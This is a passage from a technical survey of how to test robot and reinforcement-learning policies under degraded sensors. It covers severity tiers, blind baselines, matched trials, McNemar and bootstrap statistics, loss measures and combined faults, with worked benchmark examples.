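The lowest tier should have a magnitude of zero, so that the fault code runs but changes nothing. If its score differs from the nominal score by more than chance would explain, something other than the fault differs between the two conditions. *LIBERO-MOR* would have benefited from this check. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 97.0 per cent of nominal runs. At the mildest tiers, its success rate was 74.0 per cent with pixel noise of 1 per cent, 74.5 with JPEG quality of 90, 74.0 with slightly changed lighting and 76.0 with joint errors of about half a degree. It would be odd for four slight and unrelated changes to lower the success rate by almost the same amount, 21 to 23 points. Part of the loss may come from something that all the perturbed runs share. If so, comparisons between the benchmark's tiers are more reliable than comparisons with its nominal score.

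Even at the top tier, the task must be solvable with the remaining information. If the car's GPS is dead and its camera is covered, no policy can find the goal, so every policy will score about the same. The test then shows only that the task needs these sensors, which the tester could have known without running it.

A blind policy, one trained without the channel in question, serves as a baseline. Its score is the same at every tier because the fault never reaches it. A policy that scores above this baseline still gets useful information from the damaged channel, while one that scores below it would do better without the channel because the bad readings are making its decisions worse. Brandt and colleagues similarly compare their estimation models with always predicting the average, and identify the lowest severity at which a model does no better than that. Every model they tested did worse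 than this prediction in at least one setting.

The floor also helps the tester choose the top tier. If the blind policy does well, the tester can remove the channel completely and still learn something about the other policies, but if the blind policy scores near zero, the top tier has to leave part of the signal intact. One test may need both rules if its tasks differ in how much they depend on the sensor.

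### CAP: a humanoid with a failing depth camera

*CAP* (2026) applies both rules to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy controls the legs of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a forward-facing depth camera, which measures a distance at each pixel. The robot has to climb stairs, step onto platforms, cross gaps and clear hurdles. It can feel each stair with its feet, but it has to see a gap before reaching it.

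The policy uses the output of two networks at every step. One receives the depth image and body readings, such as joint angles and rotation speed, ten times a second, and learns to reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted one. The other summarises the last five body readings fifty times a second. During training, the program sometimes replaces the image network's output with zeros, adds noise to it or swaps it with the output from another simulated robot, so that the policy learns to walk even when this output is wrong.

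The training uses three severity profiles:

| Fault in the depth image | Nominal | Degraded | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at each step (standard deviation) | 0.01–0.05 | 0.05–0.4 | 0.05–0.4 |
| Invalid pixels | 1–2% | 10–60% | 10–60% |
| Size of blocked patches | 10–15 pixels | 20–30 pixels | 20–30 pixels |
| Probability of a blocked patch | 5–10% | 15–30% | 15–30% |
| Probability of a blocked edge | 1–5% | 5–30% | 15–40% |
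| Duration of a blocked edge | 5–15 frames | 15–40 frames | 20–50 frames |
| Share of the run with no image | 0 | 5–40% | 20–100% |

A level from 0 to 10 sets the position within each range. The program raises the level when a simulated robot succeeds often and lowers it when the robot fails often. This is useful in training, but it would test better policies under harder conditions, so the tests use fixed levels. The Severe tier has the same noise, invalid pixels and patches as Degraded, but differs in the blocked edges and, most of all, in how long the image disappears.

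On platforms, gaps and hurdles, the training replaces Severe with Degraded and limits complete image loss to 5 per cent of the run. The tests also use Severe only on stairs. The "Clean" test condition is the Nominal profile at levels 0 to 3, so it still contains light noise. "Noisy" is Degraded at levels 7 to 9. Full failure is Severe at level 9, which leaves the robot without an image for about 92 per cent of the run if the levels divide the range evenly. Each policy controlled 4,096 simulated robots, split evenly across the four terrains, and was tested with three random seeds and the same noise as the others. The robots had 20 seconds to cross a 10-metre course near the top of the difficulty range, with stairs of roughly 19 to 23 cm.

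*CAP* compares its policy with three others. Hiking passes the depth image to the policy without learning to reconstruct anything. PIE also learns to reconstruct the height of the terrain. Both were trained with the same depth noise as CAP. The third, a switching policy, monitors the error in its own image reconstruction. When the error exceeds a threshold, it cuts off the camera pathway and walks using body readings alone. The table gives success rates as percentages.

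| Policy | Clean, average | Noisy, average | Noisy, stairs | Noisy, platforms | Noisy, gaps | Noisy, hurdles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 99.6 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| PIE | 97.9 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 76.8 |
| Hiking | 91.3 | 47.6 | 70.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 | 73.4 |
| Switching policy | 93.6 | 20.1 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiking almost never crossed a gap under Noisy, even though it had trained with this noise. The switching policy kept 80.6 per cent on stairs and nothing on the other three terrains, as expected of a robot that walks blind. Its average of 20.1 mainly reflects the choice of terrains, because those three need the camera.

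The comparison is also unfair to switching, because this policy trained only with nominal noise and its threshold came from clean images, so heavy noise triggered the switch even where the depth image was still useful. *CAP* therefore includes a second switching policy with the same depth noise in training and a matched network size. Across the four terrains and an added mixed course, its average success was 98.0 per cent under nominal conditions, 91.9 at low Degraded levels and 86.3 at high ones, compared with 99.4, 98.7 and 97.6 for CAP. With the camera fully covered on stairs, success was 85.0 per cent for the switching policy and 93.8 for CAP. The gap at high Degraded levels is about 11 points, against 78 in the main comparison, although the added course means that the two gaps are not strictly comparable.

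Even the matched version provides little evidence about switching itself. The researchers tried ten thresholds on separate validation runs and chose the one with the best average, which was the highest they tried. With that threshold, the policy spent less than 1 per cent of its time in blind mode at every test stage, including the one with the covered camera. After training with noise, the policy did better when it kept using a poor image than when it discarded it.

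Training with noise explains only part of CAP's result. A version trained without the graded depth noise still averaged 89.2 per cent under Noisy, 8.7 points below the full policy. Removing the body-reading network lowered the score by 3.6 points.

### The eight-stage sweep and the hardware trials

*CAP* tests policies at eight stages, from nominal depth through the Degraded levels to severe failure, because two test conditions can't show whether a policy declines steadily or collapses at some point between them. It tests the severe end only on stairs. It also plots a blind policy alongside the others as a lower baseline.

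On platforms, gaps and hurdles, the blind policy stays near the bottom throughout. CAP declines gradually, PIE mildly and Hiking steadily, while the switching policy from the main comparison drops abruptly at the stage that trips its threshold. On stairs, where blind walking works, CAP stays close to the blind policy even under severe degradation. The switching policy remains below the blind one, even when the image is almost entirely gone and it should be walking blind itself. Without the blind policy as a baseline, the switching policy's 80.6 per cent on stairs under Noisy would have looked respectable.

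The researchers then ran CAP on a real G1 with no further training. They used an Intel RealSense D435i depth camera and did not fill holes in its images or smooth them over time. Each cell of the table shows the number of successes in five trials.

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Partly blocked | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 19 of 20 |
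| Fully covered | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 20 |

The bottom row includes the combinations that the simulated tests left out, and its results support that omission. With the camera covered, the robot succeeded in every trial on stairs but failed all 15 on courses with a platform or a gap, because it can't detect an approaching edge from its body readings. The contrast is large enough to trust despite the small numbers, but the individual cells are imprecise. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent. Only CAP ran on the robot, so the trials don't show whether its lead over the other policies holds on hardware. The results also don't report how much of the camera was covered in the partly blocked tier, which another laboratory would need to know to reproduce it.

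Two further runs show the effect of timing. On a mixed course, the robot climbed the stairs with its camera covered, then crossed the gap and walked down the other side after the researchers uncovered the camera. In another run, the camera stayed covered while the robot went from the top of a staircase onto flat ground. The robot took one extra high step, as if the stairs continued, before returning to a normal stride. A version trained without deliberately corrupting the image network's output took two extra high steps. The image network carries its terrain estimate forward, so without new images to correct it, the network was still estimating stairs.

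## Running matched trials and scoring the loss

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs with a healthy camera and in 80 of 100 with a degraded one. The difference could come from the camera, from harder starting positions in the second batch, or from luck. Matched trials rule out the starting positions and can reduce the role of luck. In a matched trial, the nominal and degraded runs share the same task, starting state and random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. The whole procedure has six steps:

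1. Freeze the policy's weights, along with the averages and spreads that rescale its inputs.
2. Before any run, write a list that gives each trial a task, a starting state, a random seed and a fault with all its settings.
3. Run every trial in both conditions, and run the nominal condition a second time.
4. Use the same list for every policy.
5. Repeat the test on several copies of each policy, trained from different seeds.
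6. Report the raw score in each condition, how many trials changed outcome in each direction, and the uncertainty of each figure.

The tester has to list the faults before seeing any scores, because someone who has seen some can choose faults that favor one of the policies, even without meaning to.

### What a shared seed fixes

The reasoning behind matched trials in reinforcement learning comes from *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024). In a deterministic simulator, a policy with a fixed seed repeats its behaviour exactly, so an undisturbed run shows what would have happened without the fault. A doctor can't make this comparison, because the same patient can't be observed both with and without a treatment. The protocol runs a trained policy for a series of episodes, starts the fault halfway through,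 and compares the result with an undisturbed series. It subtracts any gap that existed before the fault, a method called difference-in-differences. With matching seeds that earlier gap is zero, so only the gap after the fault starts counts.

Matched trials may require seeding the policy as well as the simulator. GR00T N1.5, the policy that Wang and colleagues tested on household tasks, draws random numbers whenever it generates actions. When they left those draws uncontrolled, two runs from the same starting state produced different actions. Setting the policy's seed once at the start of each run made the actions repeatable. The fault code also needs its own random number generator. If it shares one with the policy, adding noise to a sensor uses up numbers that the policy would otherwise have received, which changes the policy's random choices.

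Outcomes can vary a lot between runs even when the seeds match. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) compared edited and unedited versions of a robot policy from identical starts. When they reran a policy with unchanged weights on the same seeds, about a third of the paired outcomes flipped. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 trials the first time and 8 of 16 the second. If a tester had degraded a sensor before the second batch, this drop would have looked like an effect of the fault. The second nominal run in step 3 shows how many outcomes change without any fault.

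### One drop, two results

A fall from 90 successes to 80 can arise in several ways. The table gives two of them.

| 100 matched trials | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both conditions | 80 | 72 |
| Lost (success only in the nominal condition) | 10 | 18 |
| Gained (success only in the degraded condition) | 0 | 8 |
| Failure in both conditions | 10 | 2 |
| Standard error of the drop | 3 points | 5 points |
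| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.002 | 0.08 |

McNemar's test uses only the trials that changed outcome. If the fault made no overall difference, each of those trials would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For b losses and c gains, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which applies the test to paired robot trials, gives the exact formula:

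p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b+c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of b + c, and any result above 1 is set to 1. Case A is like ten coin tosses that all land the same way, so p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002. In case B, the split is 18 to 8, which gives p = 0.076. This is weak evidence that the fault did any harm, although the drop is the same size as in case A.

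Case B is also what a tester would expect from two unrelated batches of runs. If success in one condition had no connection with success in the other, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the trials would succeed in both. Pairing then has no benefit, as the formula for the variance of the drop shows:

Var(nominal − degraded) = Var(nominal) + Var(degraded) − 2 Cov(nominal, degraded)

The covariance is positive when the same trials tend to succeed in both conditions. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives, for an economic simulation, that pairing reduces the variance only if the covariance is positive. The covariance is zero in case B, but in case A it is large enough that separate batches would need nearly three times as many trials for the same precision.

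A Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a single success rate. It runs from 83 to 94 per cent for 90 successes in 100 trials, and from 71 to 87 per cent for 80. The two intervals overlap in both cases, so a reader who sees only the intervals could miss the clear loss in case A.

Wang and colleagues ran 80 matched trials for each fault setting. When they rotated the camera by up to 2 degrees, the policy succeeded in 59 trials, the same number as without the rotation. But 8 of the 80 outcomes changed, with 4 successes becoming failures and 4 failures becoming successes. The middle level of dimmed lighting turned 5 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes. The strongest blur turned all 59 successes into failures, and the other 21 trials still failed.

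A trial that failed with the normal sensor can succeed with the faulty one because a slightly different image sends the arm along a slightly different path, which can change the outcome of a borderline trial. Such a success doesn't show that the fault helps. The camera result doesn't prove that the small rotation is harmless, since the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from −6.3 to 7.5 points.

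The nominal score may be a little too high. Wang and colleagues kept only the 4 of 16 candidate tasks in which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 nominal runs. The policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 screening runs for those four tasks, which is also its nominal score in the final test, so the same runs may have been used for both. If so, tasks that passed the screening partly by luck inflate both the nominal score and the measured loss. Scoring on new starting states after the screening avoids this.

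### When trials are not independent

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) points out that several seeds on one task may violate this assumption. The measured drop is still valid, but the p-value may not be. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), for instance, ran three pairs on each seed of a frozen robot policy. Repeats of one scene tend to turn out alike, so the paper uses a cluster bootstrap. This method draws whole seeds, with all their repeats, at random with replacement and recalculates the drop, thousands of times over. The spread of the recalculated drops gives a confidence interval for the drop.

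In reinforcement learning, the largest cluster is often the set of trials run on one trained copy of the policy. Suppose five copies are trained with the same algorithm and each is run on 100 matched trials. Under the fault, they lose 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30 successes and gain none, an average drop of 10 points. Treating the 500 trials as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 13 points. Treating the five copies as the units gives −4 to 24 points, because most of the average comes from one copy. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about the algorithm. Trials on a single copy are enough to judge whether that copy is safe to use. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest ten seeds as the default.

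At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one harmless fault in 20 will appear harmful or helpful by chance, so tests of many faults need a correction. *Measure First, Then Allocate* uses the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. In the household experiments, a camera rotation of up to 10 degrees turned 18 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes, for an exact p-value of 0.043. That is the seventh smallest of the 12 fault settings, so Holm multiplies it by 6 to give 0.26, well above the threshold. The paper's own intervals don't correct for the number of settings.

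### Four measures of loss

Let N be the nominal score and D the degraded score.

| Measure | Formula | For 90 and 80 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | N − D | 10 points |
| Relative loss | (N − D)/N | 11% |
| Retention | D/N | 89% |
| Area under the degradation curve | Average score over a range of severities, often divided by N | Needs scores at several severities |

The absolute drop can make a weak policy look robust because a low success rate cannot fall far. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of mid-run changes, SmolVLA's drop of 11.0 points was the smallest of 14 policies. But it succeeded in only 26.1 per cent of undisturbed runs, so its relative loss was 42 per cent. MolmoAct2 dropped by 13.4 points from 80.3 per cent, a relative loss of 17 per cent.

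Relative loss still subtracts gains from losses, so it hides some of the losses unless lost and gained trials are also reported separately. The changes turned 56.1 per cent of SmolVLA's successes into failures. MolmoAct2 lost 1,336 of its 6,427 successes, or 20.8 per cent, but succeeded in 264 trials that it had failed without the changes.

Retention can also mislead when applied to reinforcement-learning returns, because it changes when a constant is added to every return. Suppose the GPS car's return falls from 8 to 4, a retention of 50 per cent. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 to every run, the returns become 18 and 14 and retention rises to 78 per cent, although the car drives the same way and the drop is still 4. Retention makes no sense for negative returns, since a fall from −200 to −300 gives 150 per cent. It works for success rates because zero has a fixed meaning there, but it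 is unreliable when the nominal rate is close to zero.

The area under the degradation curve summarises a test with several severities. To calculate it, the tester averages the scores at each pair of neighbouring severities, multiplies by the distance between them, adds up the results, and divides by the width of the range. This requires a numerical scale, since named tiers such as "mild" and "severe" have no distance between them. The area also doesn't show where a policy fails. At five equally spaced severities, scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 give an area of 50, and so do scores of 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0.

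Dividing the area by the nominal score can reverse a ranking. In his bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) used PPO to train policies to balance a pole on a moving cart. He tested five copies of each policy for 100 episodes at each of six noise levels. The standard policy's average return fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at the strongest level. The table shows how much higher or lower the average return was for a policy with memory than for the standard one.

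| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with memory minus standard policy | −229 | −248 | −259 | −63 | +121 | +132 |

The policy with memory had the largest normalised area of the four policies in the thesis, but its average return over the whole noise range was about 99 lower than the standard policy's. It looks robust because its return was poor without noise and changed little as noise was added. Someone who expects noise of 0.4 or more should still choose it, but can't learn that from the normalised area alone. *ARB4WM* (2026), which tests agents that learn a model of their environment, instead divides the area by a constant that doesn't depend on the agent, so a poor nominal score still lowers the agent's result.

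Averages over time can also hide how an agent's performance changes. Fujimoto and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three agents all average a return of 10 while conditions worsen. One keeps a steady score, whereas another starts with the highest return and ends with the lowest.

A success rate also doesn't measure how far a failed run got. Wang and colleagues divided each household task into milestones, such as turning on the tap before rinsing the sink. The middle camera rotation and the mildest blur lowered the success rate equally. Of the successes that turned into failures, 4 of 21 with the rotation and 8 of 22 with the blur ended before the first milestone, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference between the two faults. With the strongest blur, however, all 59 runs failed before the first milestone.

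### Rankings with and without faults

*LIBERO-MOR* shows how the choice of measure affects a comparison of policies. Chen and colleagues ran seven policies on 200 nominal trials each and on 13,200 trials with one of 22 changes. All seven are vision-language-action policies, like those in the household tests and in the combined-fault tests below. Success rates and retention are in per cent.

| Policy | Nominal | Perturbed | Drop (points) | Retention |
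|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 |

CogACT scored one point below AVA-VLA in the nominal test but 8.7 points above it under perturbation. The nominal gap amounts to 2 trials out of 200, which is too small to separate the two policies, so only the perturbed test distinguished them. UniVLA lost fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT but retained a smaller share of its nominal score, so the order of those two depends on which measure is used.

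The overall ranking also depends on the mix of changes, which includes reworded instructions and delayed commands. Averaged over only the 13 changes in the vision and proprioception categories, π0.5 scores 58.2 per cent and TBD-VLA 58.3, so π0.5 loses its lead. CogACT's lead over AVA-VLA stays at 8.7 points.

Drop and retention both depend on the nominal score, which is a concern here because several very slight changes each lowered π0.5's score by more than 20 points. One possible cause is the time limit. The paper gives a limit of 220 steps for all 40 tasks, but Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 steps for the ten longest of the same tasks. If the shorter limit had applied only to the perturbed runs, a perfect policy might have failed nearly all of those ten tasks and scored about 75 per cent, close to π0.5's scores with those slight changes. This is a guess, and π0.5's score of 93.0 per cent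 with five extra objects on the table contradicts it.

### Several faults at once

A robot with a dirty lens may also have a loose camera mount, and separate tests of the two faults don't show what happens when both occur. Sawada and Kasahara designed LIBERO-CTRL to measure this. They chose ten starting states for each of 40 tasks and assigned a fixed set of changes to each, giving 400 matched configurations per severity tier. Every policy ran each configuration seven times, once with each of six kinds of change and once with all six together, using exactly the same settings. Three success rates summarise the results:

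- The independence prediction multiplies the six separate success rates. It is the share of configurations that would survive every change separately if the failures were unrelated.
- The observed conjunction is the share of configurations that really did succeed under every change separately.
- Simultaneous success is the share that succeeded with all six changes together.

One illustration applies six changes to six imaginary configurations. Three of the changes each cause one failure, each in a different configuration, and the other three cause none. The independence prediction is (5/6)³ = 0.579. Three configurations succeed under every change separately, so the conjunction is 3/6 = 0.500. Two succeed with all the changes combined, so simultaneous success is 2/6 = 0.333. If the three failures had all occurred in the same configuration, the prediction would still be 0.579, but the conjunction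 would be 5/6 = 0.833. Separate success rates can't distinguish these situations because they don't show which configurations failed.

The gap between simultaneous success and the prediction therefore has two parts:

simultaneous − prediction = (conjunction − prediction) + (simultaneous − conjunction)

In the illustration, −0.246 = −0.079 − 0.167. The first part reflects how much the separate failures overlap, and the second reflects what changes when the faults act together. In the real tests, the first part was positive for five of the six policies at every tier, which means that different changes tended to defeat the same configurations. (The sixth almost never succeeded with all changes combined.)

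Changes in opposite directions can offset each other in the second part. An emergent failure is a configuration that succeeds under each of the six changes separately but fails under all six together. A compensated success is one that fails under at least one separate change but succeeds under all six together. The table gives four results as percentages of the 400 configurations, with the net change in percentage points.

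| Policy and tier | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Total changed | Net change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.5 | 13.75 | 27.25 | +0.25 (−6.0 to 6.5) |
| UniVLA, lowest | 16.5 | 12.5 | 29.0 | −4.0 (−10.0 to 2.3) |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25 | 13.25 | 33.5 | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75 | 11.75 | 34.5 | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.8) |

For OpenVLA-OFT, 109 of the 400 outcomes changed, even though the combined test appears to match the separate ones almost perfectly. VLA-JEPA had the highest share of changed outcomes, at 34.5 per cent, and UniVLA had the highest among results with no clear net change, at 29.0 per cent. At the lowest tier, VLA-JEPA failed in 13.0 per cent of the combined runs. Three quarters of those failures were in configurations where it had succeeded under each change separately, so a tester with only the separate results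 would have expected those runs to succeed.

Some policies choose actions partly at random, so some outcomes might have changed even without the perturbation. To check this, Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 perturbed runs with a new seed for each of the three policies that do so, π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA. The share of emergent failures moved by at most 2.25 points and that of compensated successes by at most 2.75. The net change was less stable. At the middle tier, π0.5's went from −7.0 to −3.0 points.

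The check shows that the rates are stable, but not that the same configurations fail again. Imagine a policy that succeeds purely by chance, in 97 per cent of runs with any single change and 83 per cent with all six. It would succeed in all six separate runs with probability 0.97⁶, also about 83 per cent. Emergent failures and compensated successes would each have a probability of 0.83 × 0.17, or 14 per cent. About 28 per cent of outcomes would change, and a new seed would give nearly the same rates, even though no configuration was harder than any other. A stronger check would count how many configurations had different outcomes in the two sets of runs. The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are more convincing, because these policies don't choose actions at random.

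Only two of the six changes, camera position and image quality, affect how the robot senses the scene, so these figures don't measure how sensor faults combine. But the same design works for sensor faults alone. With three faults, it requires four degraded runs per configuration, one for each fault and one for all three together. If many emergent failures appear, the tester can add runs with each pair of faults to find which combination causes them.

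## How much standard policies lose under degraded observations

A policy trained on clean sensor readings with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm can lose most of its performance when all its readings become noisy. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-legged runner rewarded mainly for moving forward, a policy trained with PPO averaged a return of 5,751 with clean readings and 901 with random noise added to every reading.

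Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, ran this test to demonstrate a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks, from walking robots to dexterous hands. The collection introduces faults through three pieces of code called disruptors:

- The observation disruptor takes the true state s and gives the policy a false one, s̃ = D(s). It can also falsify the reward, which affects only a policy that is still learning.
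- The action disruptor alters a command after the policy has chosen it.
- The environment disruptor changes the robot or its surroundings, for instance the length of its torso or the strength of the wind.

Each disruptor can add random noise or follow an adversary's choices, and it can act at every step or at intervals. The user can switch it on during training or only afterwards. Gu and colleagues call the second option post-training evaluation. It matches a degraded-sensor test of a frozen policy.

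They plot the HalfCheetah results as curves, and Wibowo and colleagues give the returns as numbers. Every policy had been trained without noise.

| Noise during the test | Standard deviation | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| On the readings | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On the readings | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On the commands | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| On the commands | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

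### Why equal noise is not an equal test

Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong changes, so this comparison does not establish that bad readings harm the policy more than bad commands. An error of 0.10 in a joint angle is about 6 degrees, while an error of 0.10 in a motor command is a twentieth of its range from −1 to 1. HalfCheetah also has 17 readings and only 6 commands, so the observation test adds nearly three times as many errors at each step.

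Those errors reach the robot only through the policy's commands. For a policy without memory, a small error in the readings changes a command by roughly

δa = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₁₇δ₁₇

where δ₁ is the error in the first reading and g₁ is how strongly the command responds to that reading. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the resulting noise in the command has standard deviation

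σ · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₁₇²)

If every g is 1, noise of 0.10 on the readings becomes noise of 0.10 × √17 = 0.41 on the command, four times as much as in the matching action test. If every g is 0.1, the noise on the command is only 0.04. The comparison in the table therefore depends on how steeply this network's output changes with its inputs and on the units of each reading.

A tester can compare sensor noise with command noise more fairly by recording how much the noisy readings change the commands, then adding noise of that size directly to the commands in a separate test. If the results will inform a hardware decision, the noise in both tests should match the errors of the real devices, as with severity tiers.

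The two noise levels also miss the most informative part of the curve. The policy had already lost 84 per cent of its return at the lower level, so it had little more to lose at the higher one. Testing levels such as 0.01 and 0.03 would show where the decline begins. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the PPO policy for Hopper lost only 8 per cent to random noise, but the robot and the limit on the noise were different.

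Gu and colleagues used three training seeds for each single-robot experiment, which makes smaller differences hard to interpret. In their reward experiment, policies trained with noisy rewards and tested without noise had returns of 6,812 and 6,351, which are 18 and 10 per cent above the baseline. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances in training may improve performance. With so few seeds, the gain could also be due to chance, and if it is, the gap between 901 and 616 could be too. The fall from 5,751 to 901 is far larger than these differences.

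In another experiment, a large language model generated the false readings for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The prompt contained the current readings, the last two rewards, and instructions to revise the readings slightly within a stated range. PPO's return fell further than it did with random noise drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8. But that noise is always positive, so it equals a constant offset of 0.5 plus zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of clever timing from that of a different kind of error. It also does not measure the worst case, because nobody trained the language model to attack this policy.

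### A moved camera

HalfCheetah's policy receives numbers, but policies that act on images face other faults, such as a camera that points in a slightly different direction than in training. *RL-ViGen* (2023), a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, tests frozen policies under this camera shift. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its results in 2026, including those for Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated human-like hand handles objects.

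The next table gives success rates in per cent for six training methods. The camera tests change the camera's position, orientation and field of view, and the colour tests change the colours of the background, the object and the table. In the taxonomy Wibowo and colleagues use, a colour change counts as a change to the initial state, so only the camera columns measure a sensor fault.

| Method | End of training | Camera, easy | Camera, hard | Colours, easy | Colours, hard |
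|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89 | 73 | 51 | 62 | 32 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 71 | 16 | 65 | 60 |
| SRM | 67 | 61 | 13 | 59 | 37 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 | 9.9 | 42 | 23 |
| CURL | 86 | 61 | 23 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

In the easy camera test, SGQN and PIE-G each keep about 82 per cent of their earlier success rate. In the hard test, SGQN keeps 57 per cent and PIE-G only 19. PIE-G's colour results would have been a poor predictor of this drop, because its success rate barely changed between the easy and hard colour tests.

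VRL3's success rate fell from 90 per cent under nominal conditions to zero on the easy test, and it stayed at zero on the hard one. On a graph of success against severity, its line from easy to hard would be flat, flatter than PIE-G's. A flat line can mean that a policy copes with every level of severity or that it already fails every time, so the graph needs to include the nominal score and an axis that starts at zero. Finding out how much colour change VRL3 tolerates would take a test milder than the easy one.

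The small losses in this table are uncertain because the "End of training" column doesn't come from matched trials. Wibowo and colleagues used a digitising tool to read those figures off the published learning curves, averaging the last 10 per cent of training. Misreading a curve would change the calculated loss, as would any difference in how the original researchers scored training and the final tests. If PIE-G's true end-of-training score were 81 or 91 instead of 86, its loss in the easy camera test would be 12 or 22 per cent instead of 17. Its loss in the hard test would stay between 80 and 82 per cent.

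The driving tests in the same benchmark may also have this problem. SVEA appears to do 8 per cent better in mildly changed weather than at the end of its training. That may be a real improvement, but a mismatched reference could produce the same result.

"Easy" and "hard", like the severity tiers of other benchmarks, rank only one kind of change on one set of tasks. *RL-ViGen* concludes that none of the methods handled every task and every kind of change. It did not test any of them on a real robot.

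### Navigation with a failing sensor

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, simulated a sensor that failed only in part of a maze. A robot had 50 steps to reach a goal in the 10-by-10-metre maze. Each run had a square zone at a random spot, and the sensor failed whenever the robot was inside it. Lidar, which measures distances with a laser, had random noise of up to about 5 metres added to its readings, while the camera image went black.

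The lidar policies received 20 distance readings along with the exact distance and direction to the goal. Inside a zone, they lost the readings that showed where the walls were but still received the distance and direction to the goal. The camera policies lost all their input, although the goal was always at the centre of the maze in their experiments.

Each test consisted of 100 runs and was repeated five times. With lidar and no fault, a policy trained with the algorithm TD3 succeeded in 87.2 per cent of runs and one trained with PPO in 83.0 per cent. With a 7-metre fault zone, which covers about half the maze, their success rates fell to 51.4 and 35.2 per cent. With the camera, a 3-metre fault zone reduced the success rate of DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, from 90.8 to 73.2 per cent, and that of TD3 from 88.8 to 68.4 per cent.

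A simpler test had no obstacles and put the zone around the goal. The PPO camera policy succeeded in all 100 runs with a working camera and in 5 runs with a 3-metre zone. When the image went black, the robot usually stopped and stayed where it was.

Two policies that face the same sensor-failure zone can have outages of very different lengths, which complicates the scoring. A robot that stops inside the zone has a failed sensor for the rest of the run, while one that keeps moving may get its sensor back within a few steps. To give every policy the same outage, a tester has to schedule it by time. A zone is more realistic for jamming or glare, but the results should then include the time each robot spent inside it.

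Wisniewski and colleagues also trained policies in mazes with 3-metre zones. These policies generally performed better with faults, but they did worse when the sensors worked. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for tests without faults.

| Sensor and algorithm | Trained without faults | Trained with 3 m zones | Nominal cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, TD3 | 87.2 | 69.6 | 17.6 |
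| Lidar, PPO | 83.0 | 68.0 | 15.0 |
| Camera, DreamerV3 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 4.4 |
| Camera, TD3 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 6.4 |
| Camera, PPO | 71.6 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| Camera, PPO with memory | 82.2 | 72.4 | 9.8 |

PPO with lidar lost 15 points but gained almost 19 in the largest zone, where success rose from 35.2 to 54.0 per cent. TD3 with lidar lost 17.6 points and did worse at every zone size.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a ranking of algorithms. The evaluation was repeated five times, but the paper mentions no repeated training, so one lucky or unlucky training run could account for several of the differences. Training with noise doesn't inevitably reduce performance on clean observations. The humanoid policy CAP was trained with heavy depth noise and still succeeded in 99.6 per cent of its clean runs.

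To examine how the policies failed, Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 lidar runs for each of four combinations of PPO policy and maze.

| Training | Test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
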